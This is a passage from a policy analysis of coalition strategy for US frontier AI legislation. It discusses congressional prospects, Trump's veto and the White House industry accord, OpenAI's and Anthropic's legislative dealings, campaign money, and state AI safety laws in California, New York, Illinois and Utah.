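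Some Democrats want to take AI away from the existing committees. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI, and Van Hollen, who was running against Schumer for the party's leadership, supported a joint one. Cruz said the idea "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first. Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not taken a position. Incoming House committee leaders have been lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own authority.

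A select committee might spare a broad bill from going to eight committees, but it could also spend a year on hearings, and the chairs who lost authority to it would have little reason to help its bill on the floor. A coalition with a text ready in January would do better to ask Cantwell for a hearing date than to wait for the Senate to settle the committee structure.

House members have meanwhile formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started with more than two dozen members. Its leaders are two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran. The caucus cannot approve bills, but it plans to help write them. It also intends to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened. After another incident like the one at Hugging Face, its members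 could have an explanation ready before the companies have settled on theirs. Moran sponsored the kill-switch bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu, so he is an obvious person to ask which other House Republicans might vote for a frontier rule.

The new Congress will also include members who won office with detailed AI plans. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, is joining the House. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new senator, wants to ban superintelligence and AI that designs more capable AI. They will make Democratic bills better informed and probably stricter, so the four Republicans could be harder to find.

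### What voters asked for

Democrats who want quick action cite the election. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That is a high share for a subject that hardly featured in earlier campaigns, and it gives senators of both parties reason to pay attention.

But the question combined two subjects. A voter worried about electricity prices and one worried about extinction would both have said yes, as could an investor who wanted faster construction. The answers do not show which candidate the concern helped, or whether anyone wanted audits. Fuel prices and the cost of living were also hurting Republicans. Financial Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the war with Iran and higher fuel costs might have hurt the party's candidates, but he did not mention AI as a cause.

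National polls on the pace of AI are more direct, and they show a clear majority uneasy with it. But a Republican senator can't learn from them what primary voters in Louisiana or Indiana think of a specific bill. A poll that asked Republican primary voters in one senator's state about mandatory outside tests, and gave them the strongest argument against those tests, would be more useful to an organiser than another national poll. Including that argument would make the result harder for the senator's staff to dismiss.

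### The president's veto

Trump can veto bills until January 2029. In September he said publicly that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. That month he and the heads of the largest companies signed an accord on AI, which AP describes as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and outside audits. The accord leaves room for later regulation, but Republicans who don't want to vote on a bill can cite it as proof that the president has dealt with the matter.

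A bill that Trump signs needs four Republican senators and no Republicans in the House. Overriding his veto would take seven more Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, so sponsors have good reason to find out what he would accept before they give up on him. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the AP that Democrats might do well to match their proposals to the White House's March framework, which includes child protection and limits on electricity costs, but that it might be hard to do this and still convince voters that the bill met their concerns. The framework would also replace state laws with a light national standard, so the coalition would lose most of its members if it matched the framework in full.

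The Faster Labor Contracts Act gives some idea of how many House Republicans will defy their leaders on an issue outside the party's usual programme. The bill would require employers to start bargaining soon after workers form a union, and would send the two sides to mediation and then binding arbitration if they can't agree on a first contract. Hawley leads the Senate version, and the Teamsters campaigned for it. Republican leaders controlled the House schedule, so supporters had to force a vote. The usual way to do this is a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor if 218 members sign it. Supporters got their vote in June 2026, with the backing of 20 Republicans.

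Twenty was about a tenth of House Republicans at the time. The same proportion of the 173 elected in November would be about 16, which would bring an override to 275 votes, 15 short. The actual number could be lower, because members who break with their party often hold competitive seats, and the party has just lost many of those. It could also be higher, because frontier rules do not set employers against unions and a serious AI incident could change many votes at once.

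The labour bill's supporters had advantages that a coalition for frontier AI rules would have to build. One union with members in Republican districts had one specific demand, and it had spent years building relationships with Republicans as well as Democrats. AI safety groups have few members in any district, so they would need partners whose members a representative already knows. That is a reason to settle what the Teamsters want before approaching House Republicans.

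Congress overrode only one of Trump's vetoes in his first term. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal the legal protection that websites have for what their users post. The House overrode him 322–87 and the Senate 81–13. Many Republicans who normally supported him voted to override because the bill paid for the armed forces. A frontier AI rule in the defence bill could benefit from the same reluctance to let the bill fail. A testing programme in the Energy Department would suit the bill well because the department makes the country's nuclear warheads.

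A few senior members settle the defence bill's final text in private, which is a disadvantage for a coalition. In 2024 senators hoped to attach several AI measures, including the bill to authorise the AI safety institute, to legislation that Congress had to pass. Both parties and the industry broadly supported the measures, but Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reports that a handful of Republican senators, including Cruz, kept them out. A coalition using this route needs one of the negotiators to promise not to finish the bill without its provision, and should get that promise before the committees start work in the spring.

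## Dealing with AI companies' offers and campaign money

AI companies also bargain with coalition members and can choose which ones to approach. A company that meets one group's demand makes only one concession and gains a respected partner who can tell legislators that the problem is solved.

A coalition member may have good reasons to accept a company's offer. Suppose a parents' organisation values a joint bill at 10 points and gives it a 30% chance of passing, so its expected gain is 3. A company then offers to support a weaker law that the organisation values at 5 points, with an 80% chance of passing. The expected gain from that law is 4, so the organisation accepts. If the joint bill's chance then falls to, say, 15%, the expected gain of every other partner halves, even though the company has offered them nothing.

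Accepting the offer does the parents less harm if they can seek a stronger law later. If it makes later changes difficult, they may give up the other 5 points permanently. When OpenAI and Common Sense Media made a deal in California in January 2026, other child-safety groups objected to a clause that did this.

### Two ballot measures become one

California's legislature passed two bills on chatbots and children in 2025. Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction withdrew their support from SB 243 after lawmakers weakened it, and backed AB 1064 instead, according to Tech Policy Press. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. AB 1064 would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not talk about sex or encourage self-harm, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

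Californians can also pass laws by direct vote, so Common Sense filed a ballot measure on 22 October 2025. Ballotpedia lists its main provisions as a ban on minors using certain chatbots, a ban on smartphones during the school day, and damages for harm caused by chatbots or social media. In December OpenAI filed a rival measure that mostly repeated SB 243. It would have required chatbot companies to have a plan for users who expressed suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they were talking to a machine. Under both measures, whichever got more yes votes would win, according to CalMatters (2026). A voter who wanted to protect children could therefore have helped the weaker measure defeat the stronger one.

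On 9 January 2026 the two sponsors announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to anyone who appeared to be under 18. It would also bar chatbots from simulating romance with children or claiming to be sentient, and independent auditors would look for risks to child safety. Common Sense dropped its proposed school phone ban and its proposal to bar minors from using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

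In Common Sense Media's announcement, founder Jim Steyer said that competing measures would only have confused voters. A contest would also have been expensive. According to CalMatters, Uber, Lyft and other gig-work companies spent $200 million on a successful California measure in 2020. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described what the company gained in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. He said that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate".

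### The partners who were not in the room

CITED and Tech Oversight California, two groups that had sponsored California laws on AI and deepfakes, wrote to lawmakers to oppose the merged measure. They argued that it would exempt AI companies from existing consumer laws and that its narrow definition of "severe harms" left out emotional distress. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of CITED says he was first alarmed that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without the consumer and children's groups that had been lobbying alongside Common Sense.

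Bennett's other objection was that the measure would be hard to amend. If voters approved it, the legislature could change it only by a two-thirds vote, and only in ways consistent with its purpose. A legislator who wanted to add protections against a new kind of chatbot would have needed more votes than for an ordinary bill.

In March EPIC (2026) and other organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, which they said would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and the organisations wrote that a "company with this record does not get to write the rules."

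By then OpenAI was also paying for a campaign group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. According to a San Francisco Standard investigation, as summarised on the blog of the privacy company Mysterium VPN, three OpenAI lawyers formed the group's political committee on 8 January, the day before the public announcement. Emails to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as sponsored by Common Sense and mentioned OpenAI only in the fine print. The March emails and the coalition's home page did not mention OpenAI.

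OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the effort, and the Standard described the coalition as entirely funded by the company. One nonprofit leader, quoted in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, said learning of the connection left "a very grimy feeling". At least two groups withdrew, according to Futurism. The coalition's policy list was vague and fairly uncontroversial, so OpenAI might have kept those groups if it had named itself in the first line of the email.

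### What the families ended up with

Common Sense met the opposing groups in February. The sponsors then paused the ballot measure and took the issue back to the legislature. The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September with Adam Raine's mother, Maria, present (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026)).

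| Subject | Ballot measure of January 2026 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Companies estimate users' ages | Companies use an age signal that another state law requires |
| Independent audits | Yes, with child-safety risks reported to the attorney general | Yes, with findings on compliance sent to the attorney general |
| Lawsuits by families | Limited, according to opponents | Allowed over crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful output |
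| Later changes | Two-thirds vote of the legislature | An ordinary bill |

OpenAI supported the law. In a letter to Newsom, it praised the audits and age checks and welcomed the protection of "responsible uses of memory" (a chatbot's ability to recall earlier conversations) (OpenAI, 2026). *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had spent months negotiating, sometimes heatedly. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part. Anthropic secured an exclusion because it does not allow users under 18, so the law may do little for a 16-year-old who lies about their age to use its chatbot.

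Steyer can argue that his deal turned OpenAI from an opponent of AB 1064 into a supporter of a law with mandatory audits, and Bennett's side can argue that families kept their right to sue only because other groups refused the deal. Both are probably right. But the parents didn't get everything they asked for in 2025. Adam's Law penalises companies that fail to take reasonable measures against sexual content and self-harm, but it doesn't keep minors off chatbots that cannot be made safe.

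A coalition can ask every member to promise in advance to show the others any offer it receives and wait ten days before answering, though it can't stop a member from accepting. Lawyers for the other groups can then look for limits on lawsuits and later amendments, which a member focused on its own demand may miss. If a member refuses to make the promise, the others learn early that it might accept an offer without consulting them.

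### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists four commitments:

- controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical threats;
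- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name about ten people to watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord's text has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading its own (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026).

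Suppose an auditor finds that a company released a model without finishing its tests for biological weapons. Under the accord, the auditor tells the board committee, and if the company does nothing, nobody outside has to know. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the company's published plan had promised those tests, the Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, or up to $30 million for a 30-day delay.

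The accord is still useful to a coalition because, by signing it, the companies and the president conceded that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law. A Republican senator who does not want to defy Trump could sponsor a bill that contains the four commitments, specifies who picks the auditor and adds a penalty. Executives who opposed it would have to explain in public why they object to commitments they have already accepted.

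### Anthropic's offer

OpenAI's offer in California suited parents. Anthropic's proposals to Congress suit AI safety advocates, and the same risk comes with them.

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

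Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is costly for the company, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Amodei still rejects a pause, which he thinks would be infeasible and would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Rep. Casar replied online, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The outline covers most of what audit advocates want, and its waiting period goes beyond the FRONTIER Act, but it contains nothing specific for artists or workers.

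In September the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended it in a reply that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company had always wanted any override of state law to be narrow and to come in return for a very strong federal standard. The draft would let states protect children and whistleblowers and would keep state common law on liability. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal court with an independent evaluator's assessment.

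Requiring a court order would have protected Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force its Fable 5 model off the market. It would also make emergency orders slower than under the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Commerce Secretary act first and companies challenge the order afterwards.

Mowshowitz, who favours strict rules, did not think the draft's federal standard was strong. He also objected to starting with a compromise, because legislators treat a draft as an opening bid and the company will end up with less. Cimino promised to revise the language on state law, which suggests that public criticism from safety advocates has some effect on Anthropic.

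### Whether to accept such allies

On 18 November 2026, twelve days before Amodei's outline, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

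The statement is about the company's conduct, so a signer could consistently support every item in Amodei's outline. But a coalition that appeared beside Amodei at a press conference would ask some signers, and many parents and union members, to stand next to a company they distrust.

There are still practical reasons to want Anthropic's help. When a developer says it can comply with a rule, its rivals find it harder to call the rule impossible. Anthropic also knows things about its own models that Congress does not. A law would bind competitors that ignore Anthropic's example, and in September Amodei gave this reason for preferring regulation, which he said "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

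The strongest reason for caution is that Anthropic and the coalition have different goals on the terms that are hardest to see from outside, such as who picks the evaluators and how much state law stays in force. A company can also withdraw its support after partners have given up provisions to win it. For example, Anthropic could drop the whole bill if Congress added a right to sue over training data.

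A sensible policy is to welcome a company's public support for particular clauses and publish any text the company supplies, but to take no money from it and keep it out of meetings where the groups settle their own differences. An organiser can test the support by asking the company to state in writing that it will still back the bill if stricter state laws stay in force and victims can still sue.

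### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to serve itself, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic of it since 2025.

In August 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis were promoting an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates securities brokers under government supervision. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices known for their queues, and said it would really be a government agency approving models before release (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

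Sacks went further after Amodei called for a slower pace in September. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI together make up the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. He added that fear of product liability already gives them a commercial reason to make models predictable. On this view, they are asking for regulation to protect themselves from competitors, antitrust law and lawsuits.

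Parts of this argument are right. Sacks and the organisers of the November statement agree that a company that fears its own models could stop first. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The FRONTIER Act forbids payment that depends on an audit's result, but an auditor with a contract that size would still want it renewed.

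The best reply to the charge that AI rules favor incumbents is to check who bears the cost in the bill's text. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter concerned about regulatory capture, grants that only the largest developers would have to hire the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers. A start-up would have to do far less. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to examine the market for verifiers every year, including barriers to entry and verifiers' independence.

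A coalition can strengthen this reply by leaving liability intact, as Sacks and Senator Hawley want, and by refusing an antitrust exemption. It could also have a federal official assign auditors and pay them from a fee on developers. If the leading companies then withdrew their support, that would be some evidence for Sacks's suspicion.

### China

Speaker Johnson warned that China would overtake the United States if there were a moratorium. Sacks makes the same prediction about testing before release, arguing that the federal agencies for drugs and aircraft take years to approve products.

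The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A duty to report a stolen model within 72 hours would hardly slow research, and rules on securing models make it harder for China to steal one. The objection is stronger against Amodei's waiting period. A company that built two generations of models a year and waited 60 to 90 days before using each one in development would rely on older models for that work for 120 to 180 days of the year. Ordinary research could continue, but a Chinese competitor under no such rule might catch up.

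Supporters of a waiting period can point out that Trump says the United States is "leading by a lot", and that export controls on chips help preserve the lead. They still need a rule for what happens if the lead shrinks. Congress could let the government shorten the wait after a published finding that a foreign rival is close behind, provided the safety tests are complete. China hawks would have a reason to accept this, though safety advocates would worry about officials announcing such a finding every year.

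### Slower innovation

On the morning of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to an earlier version of the Associated Press report. People who share that view point to the harm caused by delay. If an AI system could speed up the discovery of a cancer drug, patients are harmed by every month the system waits for approval. Supporters of regulation tend to count the harms that rules prevent but not the harms of delay.

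Even a good rule can cause delay if too few people are available to apply it. The Amuse on X newsletter describes an imaginary city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. This could happen with AI because few people can assess a frontier model, and AI companies compete to hire them. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants government staff to review the most advanced models. That would avoid relying on paid auditors but would require the same scarce experts.

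Models don't wait for approval under the FRONTIER Act, since audits are annual and the emergency power covers only imminent catastrophic risks. The objection about delay is stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill, which would require approval before release, and against Amodei's thresholds. Drafters could give the reviewer 45 days and allow one extension, but only with a written finding that names a specific danger. Companies would then know the longest possible wait, and an overworked office could not delay a model by leaving it unreviewed.

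Regulation would also slow careful companies less than its opponents suggest. The day before the accord, OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed internal safety tests. A law with similar standards would have delayed OpenAI only a little, and a less careful rival more.

### Campaign money

Companies and their executives can also influence who writes the laws by funding super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By early 2026 it said it had raised $125 million. Forlini reports that it opposed state AI laws and that Brockman personally gave tens of millions of dollars.

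Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First, which supports AI safeguards and has affiliated super PACs for candidates of each party. In February 2026, Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million, twice what the Alliance for a Better Future planned to spend that year but less than a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised.

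Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in a crowded Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Its advertisements focused on his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Voters could have turned against Bores over that job without having any view on frontier AI, so the race was a poor test of whether AI rules are popular.

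The advertising may have had more effect on other legislators. A state senator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in attack advertisements may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, even if the colleague wins. Organisers can check for this by listing the legislators who were interested in a bill before the advertisements ran and asking each of them again afterwards.

Money on the coalition's side can cause trouble too. Suppose Public First supports a Republican who favours audits and opposes the PRO Act, while a union campaigns for the Democrat. The union's members would see one of their coalition allies paying to defeat their candidate. It is safer for the coalition to endorse nobody and let its member groups act separately.

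OpenAI's conduct shows why organisers should look at a company's money as well as its letters of support. The company backed Adam's Law in August 2026 after its president, Greg Brockman, had helped pay for a campaign against state AI laws. The donations do not prove bad faith, because they were Brockman's own and the company has changed its strategy. But organisers could fairly ask OpenAI about them before accepting its support for a federal bill.

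#### Who pays the safety groups

Opponents likewise say that a few rich donors fund AI safety groups that present themselves as grassroots movements. Critics of Irreplaceable have pointed to its paid organisers and undisclosed donors. Sacks accuses METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but that some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

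METR is a technical organisation and does not claim to be a popular movement, so this is evidence about the independence of evaluators. The evidence would matter a great deal if Congress let METR audit Anthropic, but it does not show that bereaved parents or union members are acting for a donor.

The link between Public First and ARI is more awkward for a coalition. Carson has led both, and ARI organised several of the letters that parents, churches and unions signed. Anthropic's gift to Public First does not mean that Anthropic paid for the letters, but a bishop or union president would want ARI to tell them about the connection before a hostile newspaper reports it.

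A partner can judge whether a group is grassroots by asking whether its members could overrule its largest donor. A union's members elect its leaders and pay dues, while a campaign with one funder and a mailing list has neither check. Such a campaign can still do useful work if it names the funder in its first message to a new partner. OpenAI's coalition left its funder's name out of its emails in March.

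## Trying the coalition in state legislatures

Campaigners who don't yet have 60 votes in the U.S. Senate can try the same method in a state, where a bill usually needs only a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature. Since 2024 they have pushed frontier AI bills in California, New York, Illinois, Connecticut, Utah and Tennessee, among other states. Parents or unions backed some of these bills, and some combined a frontier rule with provisions for children or workers. Four of the bills became law, all in states where Democrats control the legislature and the governorship.

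### California: a strong bill, then a narrower one

Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general sue a developer whose model caused such a disaster.

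The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, the economic-justice group Economic Security California Action, and Encode sponsored the bill. The service workers' union SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, and the National Organization for Women later backed it, and more than 100 actors, writers, and directors signed a letter asking Governor Newsom to approve it. OpenAI, Google, and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

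Wiener made large concessions that August. He removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and perjury charges for developers who lied about their safety work, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Both chambers passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

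Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two bills protecting performers from unauthorised digital replicas. He could then turn down the actors' union on SB 1047, having already given it something it wanted more. Nobody outside his office knows whether that affected his decision, but it illustrates the risk of pursuing separate bills.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around their emphasis on transparency. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, which works on state frontier laws. Anthropic endorsed the bill. SB 53 did not require developers to hold back a dangerous model or meet a shutdown requirement, and it imposed no liability for disasters. A summer draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that too.

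Safety advocates got a law when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Two weeks later Newsom vetoed the bills that unions and parents cared about most. These were the "No Robo Bosses Act", which California's union federation had sponsored to limit automated management, and AB 1064, the parents' stronger chatbot bill.

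We can learn little about coalitions by comparing SB 1047 and SB 53, because SB 1047 had more partners but was also much stricter. The bills most likely had different results because of their content. Anthropic could accept SB 53, and Newsom had already set out the kind of bill he would sign.

### New York: parents defend a frontier bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had no chapter on children, but parents campaigned for it. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, which passed both chambers in June 2025. On 12 December more than 150 parents wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul asking her to sign it as passed. Some had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) organised the letter with ParentsTogether.

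In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project, the parents singled out one clause as crucial. Under it, a company that found a "catastrophic failure mode" could not release the model until it had fixed the problem. The parents gave three examples: a model that encourages self-harm in minors, one that helps to make bioweapons and one that evades its own safety checks. The first example overstated the bill's reach. The ban on release applied to risks of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage, so it would not have covered a chatbot that talked one teenager into self-harm.

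The technology trade association NetChoice urged a veto in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, arguing that the bill would punish developers for other people's abuse of their tools, create liability for vaguely defined misuse and add to a patchwork of state rules. The super PAC Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November, while the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision.

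Hochul shared some of the industry's objections. In a memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Bores negotiated a compromise, and Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

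The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that the sponsors wanted fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but accepted $1 million and $3 million. The test for a large developer changed from computing to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and gave the state's financial regulator power to write detailed rules.

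The governor and the sponsor almost certainly also negotiated away the ban on releasing a dangerous model, a clause the parents had called crucial. California's law has no such ban, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that New York's final text closely tracks California's. The Tech Oversight Project had already called the December signing "a key victory".

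The parents may still have helped. A governor who vetoed the bill would have had to explain the veto to bereaved families, and 84% of New Yorkers had supported the bill in a June 2025 poll. The parents seem to have influenced whether she signed it, but not its wording. If a parent later loses a child to a chatbot and looks for help in the RAISE Act, that parent could lose trust in safety groups because the law doesn't match the letter.

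### Illinois: taking the children out of the bill

Illinois is the closest thing to a direct test of whether to put child protection in a frontier bill, because legislators considered versions with and without it in the same session. In February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed a version that included it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a plan for both public safety and child protection, and large frontier developers to get outside audits.

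By May she had switched to SB 315, which covered only frontier risks. She told Moore (2026) in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that the change resulted from "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. Moore does not say who drew the red lines. Anthropic probably did not, since it also supported a House bill that kept the child protection plan. OpenAI backed SB 315 as part of a common approach with California and New York. A child protection plan would have departed from that approach, and the February bill would also have brought in chatbot companies that had no reason to care about frontier rules.

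SB 315 then passed quickly, 52–5 in the Senate and unanimously in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the law also requires the annual outside audits that advocates had failed to get in the two earlier states.

The audit clause survived because its supporters amended it. John Curran, who leads the Senate's Republicans, said he saw nothing that would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that amendments then specified who could audit and what an audit should include. Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency contributed to the changes. The audits will start in 2028, a year later than the original deadline, and the law creates no new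 civil liability.

Some objections remained. A lobbyist for TechNet, an industry group, said the state was asking private auditors for "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Jeremy Kudon, who represents AI start-ups, called the audits expensive for small companies. The law's $500 million revenue threshold exempts nearly all of them for now, but Kudon argued that fast growth would bring more of them under the law. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project had the opposite concern. He said in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that an auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan even when the plan leaves a model too risky to release.

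Child safety went into other bills in the Senate's eight-bill package, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Parents could still gain from the package, but a frontier law could now pass without their support.

### Utah and Tennessee: joint bills in Republican states

Utah's HB 286 kept the two subjects in one bill. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, later criticised the federal three-year freeze on state laws. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* describes a bill drafted with AI experts and child-safety groups. Utah's parent-teacher association and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt supported it.

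The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers with at least $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, much as California does. A developer would also have needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that children were likely to use. The bill borrowed from ordinary law to define a "child safety incident" as a chatbot behaving towards a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress if a person did the same.

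Suppose ChatGPT talked a 15-year-old out of telling her parents that she was suicidal, and she then hurt herself. If the same conduct by a person would have been reckless, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the incident to the state. The child protection duties applied to any general-purpose model behind the chatbot, even one below the 10²⁶ threshold, so a company could not have avoided them by giving children a smaller model. A companion app maker that licensed someone else's model would have had no duties.

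A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January 2026. On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios reported that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks but had not suggested any changes that would satisfy them.

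The child provisions did not protect the bill. Trump's December order against state AI laws had hinted at an exemption for child safety, as the law firm Mintz (2026) noted, and *The White House is wrong* (2026), an opinion article published by the Institute for Family Studies, accused the administration of breaking its word. But the objections were to the other half of the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about states writing national security into their laws (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*).

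The memo may not have stopped HB 286. The action log in PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026) shows that the House set the bill aside on 5 February, a week before the memo, though officials had probably begun calling Fiefia by then. The House returned the bill to the Rules Committee on 3 March and killed it on 6 March without a floor vote. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate, but the log records no Senate action.

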